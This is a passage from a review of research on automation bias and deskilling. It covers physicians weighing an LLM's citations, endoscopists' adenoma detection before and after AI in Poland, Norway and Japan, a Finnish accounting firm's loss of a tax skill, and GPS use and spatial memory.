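The 23 harmful changes are more informative about automation bias. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the model's answer in the cited passages, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one passage supported it. The passages can't truly have supported a wrong answer, but many were about the right disease or drug, which may have convinced readers.

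Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, so the causal direction is uncertain. A physician who already found the wrong answer tempting may have read the passage more generously. The small number of cases also makes the percentages imprecise. Even so, the physicians formed their own view first and then checked the sources, as people usually recommend, and this did not reliably protect them.

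AI explanations have a mixed record. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors received a model's diagnoses with explanations in different formats, and two of the formats did not clearly improve their accuracy compared with working without the model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

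Doctors may also behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of specialists' consultations with and without a chatbot's help. The researchers tried to tell the two sets of clinical notes apart and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in five areas, including diagnosis and treatment. These results are evidence against wholesale copying of the chatbot's output, but weaker evidence about automation bias, because the researchers planted no errors, and a doctor who accepts a correct suggestion writes much the same note as one who reaches the same conclusion alone.

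### Is it reasonable to check less?

The word "complacency" implies that people should have checked more. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected in 2003 that a missed failure does not prove that they should have. People have limited attention, and a sensible operator gives less of it to a part of the system that seldom fails. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure happens. To show complacency, researchers need to show that people checked less often than they should have, given the consequences.

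Suppose a machine fills prescriptions and makes one mistake in every 1,000. A pharmacist needs a minute to check each one and always catches the mistake. Checking everything takes 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, for each error caught. In general, a check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the machine is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals the error, L is the harm the error would cause, and c is the cost of checking. For a mislabeled skin cream, 17 hours may be too much. For a drug that could kill the patient, it is a bargain.

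Moray's objection is right about what a missed failure proves, and it applies fairly well to the gauge experiment, where participants had other work to do and no one was in danger. It is less persuasive for the pilots, because glancing at the other engine readings takes seconds and shutting down a healthy engine is a serious mistake. Bahner and colleagues avoided the problem by directly measuring how much participants checked. They identified the information participants needed to verify the aid's advice, and found that participants often looked at too little of it.

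People also have to estimate how often a machine fails, which they learn partly by checking it. If they check less, they find fewer errors and may conclude that the machine is better than it is. They could sensibly check more where the machine is weak, but the dermatology study suggests that they sometimes rely on signals, such as a relevant-looking citation, that don't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

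Finally, the formula includes only the error that a check might catch today, and leaves out the value of checking as practice. A pharmacist who stops reading prescriptions may be right to skip each one and still, after several years, be worse at noticing a dangerous dose.

### From missed failures to lost skill

Complacency could lead to deskilling by reducing both practice and feedback. People who check a machine's diagnosis properly have to make at least part of the diagnosis themselves. When they stop checking, they lose that practice. They also stop finding out when the machine was wrong and they would have been right, so they have less chance to correct their knowledge or their trust in the machine. As their skill fades, each check takes longer and is less likely to reveal an error (in the formula, c rises and d falls), so checking seems even less worthwhile.

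Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar argument about language models. They distinguish single failures of judgment from a habit of letting the model do one's thinking, and argue that each can occur without the other and that either can lead to skill loss.

None of this is inevitable. People who catch a machine's mistakes may learn where it is weak and rely on it more wisely, though too many false alarms may lead them to ignore it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates how people monitor machines, treats it as well established that returning control to the operator from time to time prevents complacency. Bainbridge recommended the same practice to preserve skill.

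To see whether complacency turns into skill loss, researchers need to measure the two separately. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines a measure for each. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have used an aid all along and people using it for the first time, when both groups have the aid. The skilling effect is the difference, in a withdrawal test with random assignment, between people who have just lost the aid and people who never had it.

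Suppose doctors score 70 without AI and 80 on their first day with it. After six months, they score 76 with it, while colleagues who start that day score 80, so the habituation effect is −4. If the experienced users still score 70 when the AI is switched off, the skilling effect is zero, and they have probably become complacent without losing skill. If they score 65, the skilling effect is −5, and lost skill may also explain part of their drop with the AI.

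Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that could measure both. Some doctors would always have the aid, some would never have it, and others would gain or lose it at different, randomly chosen times. Only 51 of the 274 randomized trials they reviewed dealt at all with how people's behavior changes as they keep using an algorithm. They describe the evidence on deskilling as "nascent".

No published study appears to have followed the same people from reduced checking to a loss of skill. Casner measured attention and navigation errors on a single day, and the Polish colonoscopy study did not measure how carefully doctors checked the AI. To learn whether the two are linked, researchers would need to record how often each person checked the machine over several months, then test whether those who checked least had lost the most skill.

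## Endoscopists working without AI after months of using it

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a flexible camera to look for polyps, which are growths on the lining of the large intestine, and removes any adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancer. Endoscopists can now use AI software that marks possible polyps on the video. Their performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop colorectal cancer later or to die of it.

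Endoscopy clinics record what their doctors find, so researchers can look up how well the same doctors did before AI arrived. The researchers who tested airline pilots had no earlier scores for comparison.

### Four clinics in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish clinics in roughly the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced AI at the end of 2021. Their study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, covers 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

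Because the clinics were taking part in a trial of AI in cancer screening, the equipment switched AI on or off automatically by date after adoption, and doctors could not save it for difficult patients. This makes the days with AI and the days without it fairly comparable. It does not make the months before adoption more comparable with the months after, which is the comparison relevant to deskilling.

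Before adopting AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. Afterward, working without AI, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (interval 0.53 to 0.89).

Other measures changed less, or not at all.

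| Colonoscopies without AI | Before adoption | After adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Adenomas per patient with at least one | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancer found | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Only the fall in the detection rate was statistically significant. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to turn into cancer, as before, which is somewhat reassuring. But these are rare, and the confidence interval includes both a rise and a fall of almost half.

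The clinics also differed a great deal.

| Clinic | Detection rate before | Detection rate after, without AI | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at clinics 1 and 3, where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as a possible reason, since a high rate is partly luck and tends to be followed by a lower one. That could explain the larger falls at these two clinics, but not the fall in the average, because low rates should have risen in the same way.

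The drop was also concentrated among a few doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a drop that could easily be chance. The women may have worked mostly at the clinics with high starting rates, in which case this is the same pattern.

Such uneven results make the overall figure less certain than its interval suggests. Counting each clinic as a single observation gives an average fall of 6.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 14 points to a rise of nearly 2. This calculation is more reliable if a change at a clinic affected all its doctors at once.

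### What else changed that winter

A detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor. It is the share of patients who have an adenoma multiplied by the doctor's chance of finding at least one in a patient who has any. Suppose 40 percent of the Polish patients had adenomas before adoption. The doctors were then finding at least one in 71 percent of those patients. If the share of patients with adenomas stayed the same after adoption, the doctors' chance of finding one fell to 56 percent, which would be alarming. But if that chance stayed at 71 percent and the share of patients with adenomas fell to just under 32 percent, the detection rate would have dropped just as much with no change in the doctors' performance.

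Patients examined after adoption were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and 45 percent were men, up from 38 percent. Adenomas are less common in younger people and more common in men, but adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result, so they don't explain it. The reasons for the examinations are harder to compare, because they were missing from the records for 35 percent of patients before adoption and 40 percent after.

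The workload changed even more. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, not counting those the researchers excluded. Patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients in ways the records don't show. Doctors who examine many more people may also spend less time on each. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the intestine while withdrawing the camera, which would have helped show whether this happened.

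The researchers chose a short period to limit the effect of gradual changes, but the suspension fell in the middle of it. The study included no clinics that went through the same winter without AI, which would have been a much better safeguard.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors are unlikely to have lost much ability in three months. They had decades of experience and still performed nearly half their colonoscopies without AI. People who stop practicing a physical skill altogether usually take longer than three months to lose half their gains from training.

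It is more plausible that the endoscopists looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on. In another experiment, by Du-Crow and colleagues, people reading mammograms found less when they expected help from a computer. Both experiments showed immediate effects on attention. If something similar happened in Poland, the doctors remained complacent on days when the AI was off, and might have recovered as soon as they had a reason to concentrate. Budzyń and colleagues used old records, so they could not test this.

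### Worse results even with the AI on

After the clinics adopted AI, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 colonoscopies done with it, or 25.3 percent. This was better than their 22.4 percent rate without AI in the same months, but worse than their 28.4 percent rate before adoption.

In the break-even formula, U0 is 28.4, U1 is 22.4 and A is 25.3, so adopting AI pays only if

q > (28.4 − 22.4) / (25.3 − 22.4) ≈ 2.1

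But q, the share of cases with AI, can't be greater than 1. At face value, the clinics would have been better off without AI even if it had been on for every patient. (The gap between 28.4 and 25.3 percent could be chance.)

This is hard to reconcile with the randomized trials. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combines 48 of them. With ENDO-AID, the system the Polish clinics used, detection rates were 1.26 times as high as without AI (interval 1.14 to 1.40). If nothing else had changed, the Polish doctors should have reached about 36 percent on AI days. They fell more than ten points short, so something was probably lowering their results on AI days too. Hurried examinations or patients with fewer adenomas would have this effect.

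The same figure gives an estimate of how the doctors should have done without AI. If AI helped them as much as it helps doctors in trials, their rate of 25.3 percent with AI implies a rate of about 20 percent without it. Their actual rate without AI was 22.4 percent, so there is no shortfall for deskilling to explain. If using AI had damaged only their unaided work, the gap between their rates with and without AI should have been wider than in the trials. It was narrower, with a ratio of 1.13 between the two rates. That ratio is imprecise (its interval runs from about 0.94 to 1.37), so deskilling remains possible, but other changes could account for the entire fall.

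Budzyń and colleagues propose a different way to reconcile the results. Doctors in the trials also alternated between working with and without AI. If this made them worse at working without it, the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with artificially poor unassisted performance.

*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea, because its comparison group was doctors at US veterans' hospitals that had not received the AI. In the study, 42 randomly selected facilities received a system called GI Genius, and 97 others served as controls. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the others. The benefit there can't be an illusion created by control doctors who had lost skill through using AI, although GI Genius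 is a different product from the one used in Poland.

The doctors in the veterans' study did not always use AI. In a survey of 124 of them, reported in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, about three quarters said they used it in more than 80 percent of screening and surveillance examinations. The 54.9 percent detection rate is therefore an average of aided and unaided work, qA + (1 − q)U1, and it is higher than the rate before adoption. Judged by detection rates alone, adopting AI was beneficial, whatever happened to the doctors' unaided skill. The researchers had no record of which colonoscopies used AI, so they could not measure U1, and they describe deskilling as undetermined.

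AI does not help everywhere. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 1,356 people at centers where detection was already high. AI significantly increased detection in only one subgroup. The disappointing results in Poland on days when AI was used therefore don't prove that something else went wrong, though that is still the most likely explanation.

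### The argument in the journal

A commentary published in the same journal as the Polish study called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling", as quoted in Oncology News' *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*. Budzyń and Romańczyk said in an interview published by The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most, and that the size of the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

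In one of the letters about the study that the journal printed in December 2025, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that what looks like deskilling may be "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practice that part less and turn their attention to something else. An endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps might take more care to expose hidden parts of the intestine, or to judge which growths matter. On this view, the change is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

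This could well happen on days when AI is on. But when it is off, a doctor who has stopped scanning the frames misses more, because nothing else is scanning them. The Polish study also didn't measure where the doctors' attention had gone, so it offers no evidence that they had become better at anything else.

Levartovsky and Kopylov worry about sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, hard to see and can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues had left these lesions out of the detection rate, following the large studies that linked the rate to cancer. In their reply, Budzyń's group agreed that any deskilling might be worse for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They also agreed with Kyle Lam, who wrote another letter, that less experienced doctors deserve study.

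The reply is more cautious than the interview. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori call the study "hypothesis-generating" and say the field now needs clinical studies to test whether the effect is real.

### Norway and Japan

Mori also took part in a Norwegian trial that found no such effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Before the trial, six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

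| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse at the end than at the beginning. Three of the six experienced doctors had declined and three had improved. The less experienced doctors seemed to have kept part of their gain, but their patients in the last phase were older, and almost none of the gain remained after adjustment. These doctors had done better while using AI but had learned little from it.

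The trial does not exclude a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the interval around the result includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. AI also hadn't helped them while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively, and a doctor who mostly ignores the software has little reason to become dependent on it.

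Pedersen and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were alternating between AI and unaided work when researchers measured their performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI. The decline may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI permanently, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of ability.

Doctors in Japan also alternated between working with and without AI, but their unaided work did not get worse. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that had AI in half its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. They matched 2,356 patients from the AI rooms to 2,356 similar patients from the other rooms, and tracked the doctors' results case by case. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25 percent improved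 over the three years, while those who started lower stayed about the same.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the Japanese study, calls it the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong because, as the editorial acknowledges, the study covers a single hospital and some of the researchers had helped develop the AI. Doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

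Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Japanese doctors had found more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggest that the software distracts doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. That would be a harm from using AI rather than a loss of skill, but it would make A in the break-even formula worse than it appears from the detection rate.

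In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team points out that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it. The cancers averaged about 20 millimeters across, large enough that AI should have made little difference to whether a doctor saw them. The team thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the researchers hadn't measured. This is a reasonable defense, but if the matching left such differences between the patients, it is also harder to trust small differences in the doctors' performance.

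None of these three studies compared its doctors with colleagues who never had AI. If the 42 veterans' hospitals with AI had switched it off on randomly chosen days, researchers could have compared their doctors' unaided results with those at the 97 control hospitals. That opportunity has largely passed because the agency that runs the hospitals has since bought the devices for all of them.

### Doctors who learn with AI

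All the Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before AI arrived. A doctor who trains with AI might never learn to find them without it, a problem called never-skilling. An editorial on the veterans' study, described in Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026), warns that trainees could come to rely too heavily on AI, and that it could hide gaps in their skill until they have to work without it.

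The one direct comparison, however, favored doctors who had used AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six newly trained endoscopists in Poland. Three had used the AI system ENDO-AID during their training, which included at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and the other three had trained without it. The researchers reviewed each doctor's first 1,000 independent examinations without AI. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. They also found more serrated lesions and seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the intestine, though many of the inspection times were missing from the records.

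Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts during training taught the doctors to inspect the intestine more thoroughly. This is plausible, since a trainee who sees a box around a polyp they had overlooked gets immediate feedback. But the study had only six doctors, despite having 6,000 patients. Newly trained endoscopists vary widely, and these six were not randomly assigned to their training. One unusually careful doctor in the AI group could have produced much of the difference.

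Randomized trials have so far tested trainees mainly while they were using AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five such trials and finds that AI raised adenoma detection. It names performance without AI after training as the priority for future research.

### Other specialties

There is less evidence from the rest of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish colonoscopy study. The mammogram experiment tested radiologists only while they had suggestions, so it could not show whether months of AI use had made them worse at reading mammograms alone.

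Surgeons have had a similar worry about keyhole and robotic surgery. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a conference where the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalled fearing that colleagues trained in these techniques would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He said that fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it.

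Under the break-even formula, the lost skill mattered less because the new technique came to cover so many cases. Chehade was giving an opinion, and his example depends on the new tools also working in emergencies. AI that finds polyps may not follow the same course. It might fail on an unusual growth that the doctor would also find difficult, and the doctor might get no warning.

### What health workers fear

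Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites a US survey in which 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses were worried about losing skills through overreliance on AI. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals have begun to respond with safeguards.

These percentages measure how common the worry is. Some physicians may be worried because they have noticed a decline in their own work, and others because of a news story about Polish endoscopists, but the percentages include both. Respondents may also be worried about the future, or about colleagues who depend on AI more heavily. Only a withdrawal test could show whether the respondents had lost any skill.

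People also judge their own performance unreliably, as the overconfident airline pilots showed, so a lack of worry proves little either. Calafiore reports that 40 percent of the endoscopists surveyed at the veterans' hospitals saw no effect of AI on their detection rate, although the average at their facilities had risen by more than four points. If doctors can overlook an improvement that large, they could also overlook an equally large decline.

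## Accountants and drivers after years of automation

The Polish endoscopists had used AI for only about three months when their unaided results fell. At a Finnish accounting firm, software did one difficult part of the job for years, and when the firm replaced the software in 2015, the accountants could no longer do that part properly themselves. Drivers who use satellite navigation have also had years to lose their skill at finding their way. Researchers have tested many more drivers than accountants, but they have found only a weak link between using satellite navigation and getting worse at navigating, and its cause is uncertain.

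### The firm that dropped its software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the firm, which has almost 1,000 employees and does accounting for other companies. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account.

The accountants had to track how much value their clients' buildings, machines and vehicles lost each year. A Finnish company can write down an asset at one rate in its own accounts and at another for tax. Unless someone records the difference, it grows from year to year and becomes hard to trace. The rules change often and there is little official guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

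The software calculated both sets of figures, produced a report laid out like the tax form and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The 2018 paper reports that the firm used it for over a decade, but the 2023 paper, which draws on more interviews, gives seven years, from 2008 to 2015. Managers then moved the firm to a single general accounting system that had no special functions for this work, and the accountants went back to spreadsheets.

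Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had been recording the differences between the two sets of figures. The old software had done it automatically. One accountant, called Amy in the study, said "we kind of didn't even know" that it needed doing. When the head of the department asked where certain numbers in a tax report came from, an accountant could say only that they came from the software's report. The firm had to bring in consultants from the software's maker to correct the errors.

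A badly planned changeover was partly to blame. The missing function had come up beforehand, but people thought it was a "luxury feature" and left it out. Still, accountants who understood the task would have known the step was essential, and these accountants could not list the functions they needed from the new system.

The accountants recovered by studying the regulations and the old software's manual, and by working backward from past reports to see how the software had reached its figures. They also wrote their own manuals. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent staff to outside training, which it now made compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

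### Who had lost a skill

The researchers discovered this by accident. In November 2016 they were interviewing the firm's staff about automation in general when three experienced accountants said they were struggling to do this work without the software. By 2020 the researchers had held 25 interviews with 16 people, including two at the software's maker and one at a national accounting association. Only four of the 16 had experienced the problem firsthand.

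Not all four had lost a skill they once had. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, had done the work before the software arrived and then forgot how. Amy had never done it by hand at the firm, so hers is mostly a case of never-skilling. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues count both as "skill erosion", which they define to include skills that fail to develop.

Withdrawing the software was an unplanned test of what the accountants could do without it, but nobody had recorded how well they did the job in 2008. The researchers had to rely on the accountants' memories, and people who have just lost a tool they liked may exaggerate how helpless they are without it. The incorrect balance sheets and the use of consultants are better evidence, because they show that the work had gone wrong. They don't show how much of the problem came from forgetting and how much from tax rules that had changed while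 the software was applying them.

### How the loss feeds itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a model of two vicious circles that begins with a burdensome task. People can make the task easier by doing it attentively until they become good at it, which is slow, or by giving it to a machine, which brings relief at once. The model draws on "shifting the burden", a general pattern in management theory, which the researchers illustrate with someone who treats tiredness with coffee instead of sleep.

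In the first circle, relief leads to complacency, which weakens three habits that keep a person skilled. The first is staying aware of how the work gets done. The software had a function that explained its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened it. The second is keeping up with the field. Amy recalled tuning out during training on tax rules because the software would apply them anyway. The third is checking the output. An accountant called Mary copied the software's suggested answers straight into her replies to the tax agency. As these habits weaken, people lose skill, find the task harder to do by hand, and rely on the machine even more. The lapses can also reinforce one another, since an accountant who doesn't know what the software is doing can't easily check its results.

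The second circle involved management. The software saved time and caused no visible trouble, so managers saw no reason to insist that people maintain their skills. They made one accountant responsible for attending outside training and passing on what it covered. They encouraged the others to attend but didn't require it, and nobody tested them. The one trained accountant left soon after the firm decided to drop the software.

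The accounting software seems to have made no mistakes for people to miss, unlike the machine in the gauge experiments. "There was no danger," Sue said, because the software worked. But the accountants lost practice by not checking it.

The model fits the case well, but this is expected because the researchers built it from the same interviews. They also showed it to professional accountants, who found it understandable and relevant to their work, but this feedback doesn't test whether the causes are right. The model also doesn't show how quickly skill fades. The 2018 paper suggests comparing firms that dropped the software with similar firms that kept it. To find out whether the software caused the loss, researchers would also need to test accountants who had kept doing the work by hand.

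### Fifty drivers in two mazes

Studies of satellite navigation have the numbers that the accounting case lacks. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use from detailed questions, then had the drivers navigate two virtual mazes without help.

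In the first maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with pyramids, mountains and trees in the distance. The drivers saw the paths two at a time and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. A driver who had learned that an object lay a little to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but one who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids would tend to go wrong. The second maze had eight paths. Drivers visited four of them, then had to find objects in the other four. Afterward they drew a map and described how they had done the task.

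Thirteen of the drivers returned about three years later and retook the tests. The table shows how GPS use correlated with scores in the full group, and with changes in scores among those 13. A negative number means heavier users did worse, and an asterisk marks the results Dahmani and Bohbot counted as significant.

| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours and score (50 drivers) | GPS hours since first test and change in score (13 drivers) |
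| --- | --- | --- |
| New pairs, first trial | −0.22* | 0.05 |
| New pairs, second trial | −0.08 | −0.68* |
| Map drawing | −0.22* | −0.52* |
| Navigating by landmarks | −0.20* | −0.27 |
| Landmarks used | −0.21* | −0.32* |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26* | −0.57 |

The correlations in the full group are small. A correlation of −0.22 means that GPS hours account for about 5 percent of the variation in scores. Dahmani and Bohbot used one-sided intervals because they had predicted the direction of the effect. The more usual two-sided interval for even the strongest of these correlations, −0.26, runs from −0.50 to slightly above zero. Heavy GPS users also learned both mazes about as quickly as everyone else.

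The follow-up is a better design, because it compares drivers with their earlier selves, and its correlations are larger. But the researchers had not planned it, and most of the original group didn't return. The results also differ between the two columns, with GPS use linked to performance on the first trial with new pairs only in the original study, and on the second trial only in the follow-up. The map-drawing results are more consistent. Still, these correlations don't prove that anyone got worse, because they could look the same if all 13 drivers had improved on their second visit and the heaviest GPS users had improved least. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against strong conclusions from so few people.

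### Do poor navigators just use GPS more?

Dahmani and Bohbot think GPS use caused the decline, rather than the reverse, because drivers who rated their sense of direction as poor had not spent more hours using GPS than other drivers (the correlation was 0.07). Those drivers did feel more dependent on GPS (the correlation between self-rated sense of direction and felt dependence was −0.58).

This argument depends on people judging their own sense of direction accurately, and these drivers didn't. Their ratings weren't significantly related to their performance in the eight-path maze, and drivers who rated themselves highly did somewhat worse on the second trial with new pairs in the other maze. So people who really are bad at finding their way could have been using GPS more all along without this showing up in the ratings.

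Other evidence suggests that people who doubt their sense of direction do rely on GPS more. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, surveyed 249 people, recruited mainly through a university, about what they used GPS for. Those with a poorer self-rated sense of direction reported using turn-by-turn directions more often (a correlation of −0.46), but sense of direction was not significantly linked to checking traffic and arrival times. In a subgroup of 61 who learned the layout of a virtual campus, people who felt more dependent on GPS did worse (−0.34). Topete and colleagues point out that both explanations could be true. Unsure navigators may use GPS more, get less practice and become even less sure.

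A much larger study found no link between reliance on GPS and navigation performance. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, had 817 people in the United States play a game in which they studied a map and then steered a boat to a series of goals. People who relied more on GPS took routes about as short as everyone else's. A study that large should have detected even a fairly small effect. However, the game tested how well people remember a map and steer by it, so GPS could still affect how well they learn a place by moving through it.

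Miola, Muffato and colleagues, in *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024), pooled 18 studies and found the same split. People who used GPS more tended to have slightly poorer knowledge of places, such as the ability to draw a map of them (a correlation of −0.18, interval −0.28 to −0.08), and a poorer self-rated sense of direction (−0.25, interval −0.39 to −0.12). GPS use had no clear link with the ability to find the way (0.07, interval −0.28 to 0.41). Miola and colleagues rated 16 of the 23 studies in their wider review as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

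Few of these studies address deskilling. Many of the experiments asked whether people who follow GPS along a route learn less about that route. That is an effect of cognitive offloading, and it doesn't show whether they could learn the next route unaided. Eight of the nine wayfinding experiments tested people during the task, with the GPS still on. Apart from Dahmani and Bohbot's follow-up, the closest to a withdrawal test was a 2018 experiment by Fajnerová and colleagues, which found no difference in navigation between people who had used GPS for three months and people who had not. However, Miola and colleagues put this experiment in the high-risk group.

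Age may matter too. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025), older people who depended more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests. The study suggests they may have developed their navigation skills before GPS became common. If so, the people most at risk are those who have had GPS since they first traveled alone. Their problem would be never-skilling, as it was for Amy.

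### When a lost skill is not missed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that some skills are not worth keeping. Few people need to write in cursive now that they type, or to change gears by hand in an automatic car, and the time needed to maintain such skills is better spent elsewhere.

Finding the way without GPS is close to being a skill of this kind for most city drivers. GPS is nearly always available, and a driver whose phone dies can ask for directions and arrive late. The skill matters much more in the Canadian Arctic. Dahmani and Bohbot cite research on the Inuit, who traditionally navigate by the wind, snowdrifts and the sky. GPS's direct route may be unsafe there, and a traveler who depends on the device can die if it breaks down.

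Whether the accountants needed to keep their skill is harder to judge. Rinta-Kahila (2024), in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, reports that the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial. The manager had also said that profit margins in outsourced accounting are too thin for so much manual work. But the accountants were legally responsible for tax reports they no longer understood. An accountant who signs a report is vouching for it, which takes some of the skill the software had replaced, even if the software is rarely wrong. Losing the skill also made the firm dependent on the software's maker, which can demand better terms from a customer that cannot do the work itself.

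The software was doing the work, so for years nobody at the firm missed the skill. Before canceling the software, the managers could have asked each accountant to work through one client's assets by hand.

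## Students, programmers and problem-solvers when the AI is taken away

The accountants and drivers had relied on their machines for years, but nobody had assigned the machines at random, so it was hard to tell how much harm they had done. In chatbot experiments, researchers choose at random who gets the AI, which makes its effect easier to measure. But they usually take it away within the hour and test people immediately, so most of these experiments don't measure the effects of long-term use.

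In three such studies, people who had practiced with AI did worse alone than people who had practiced without it, but in several others they did better. The outcome seems to depend on what people asked the AI to do and on how much they would have learned by practicing without it. Most of the participants were still learning, so the results are more relevant to never-skilling (failing to acquire a skill) than to deskilling (losing one).

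### Fractions with a chatbot, then without

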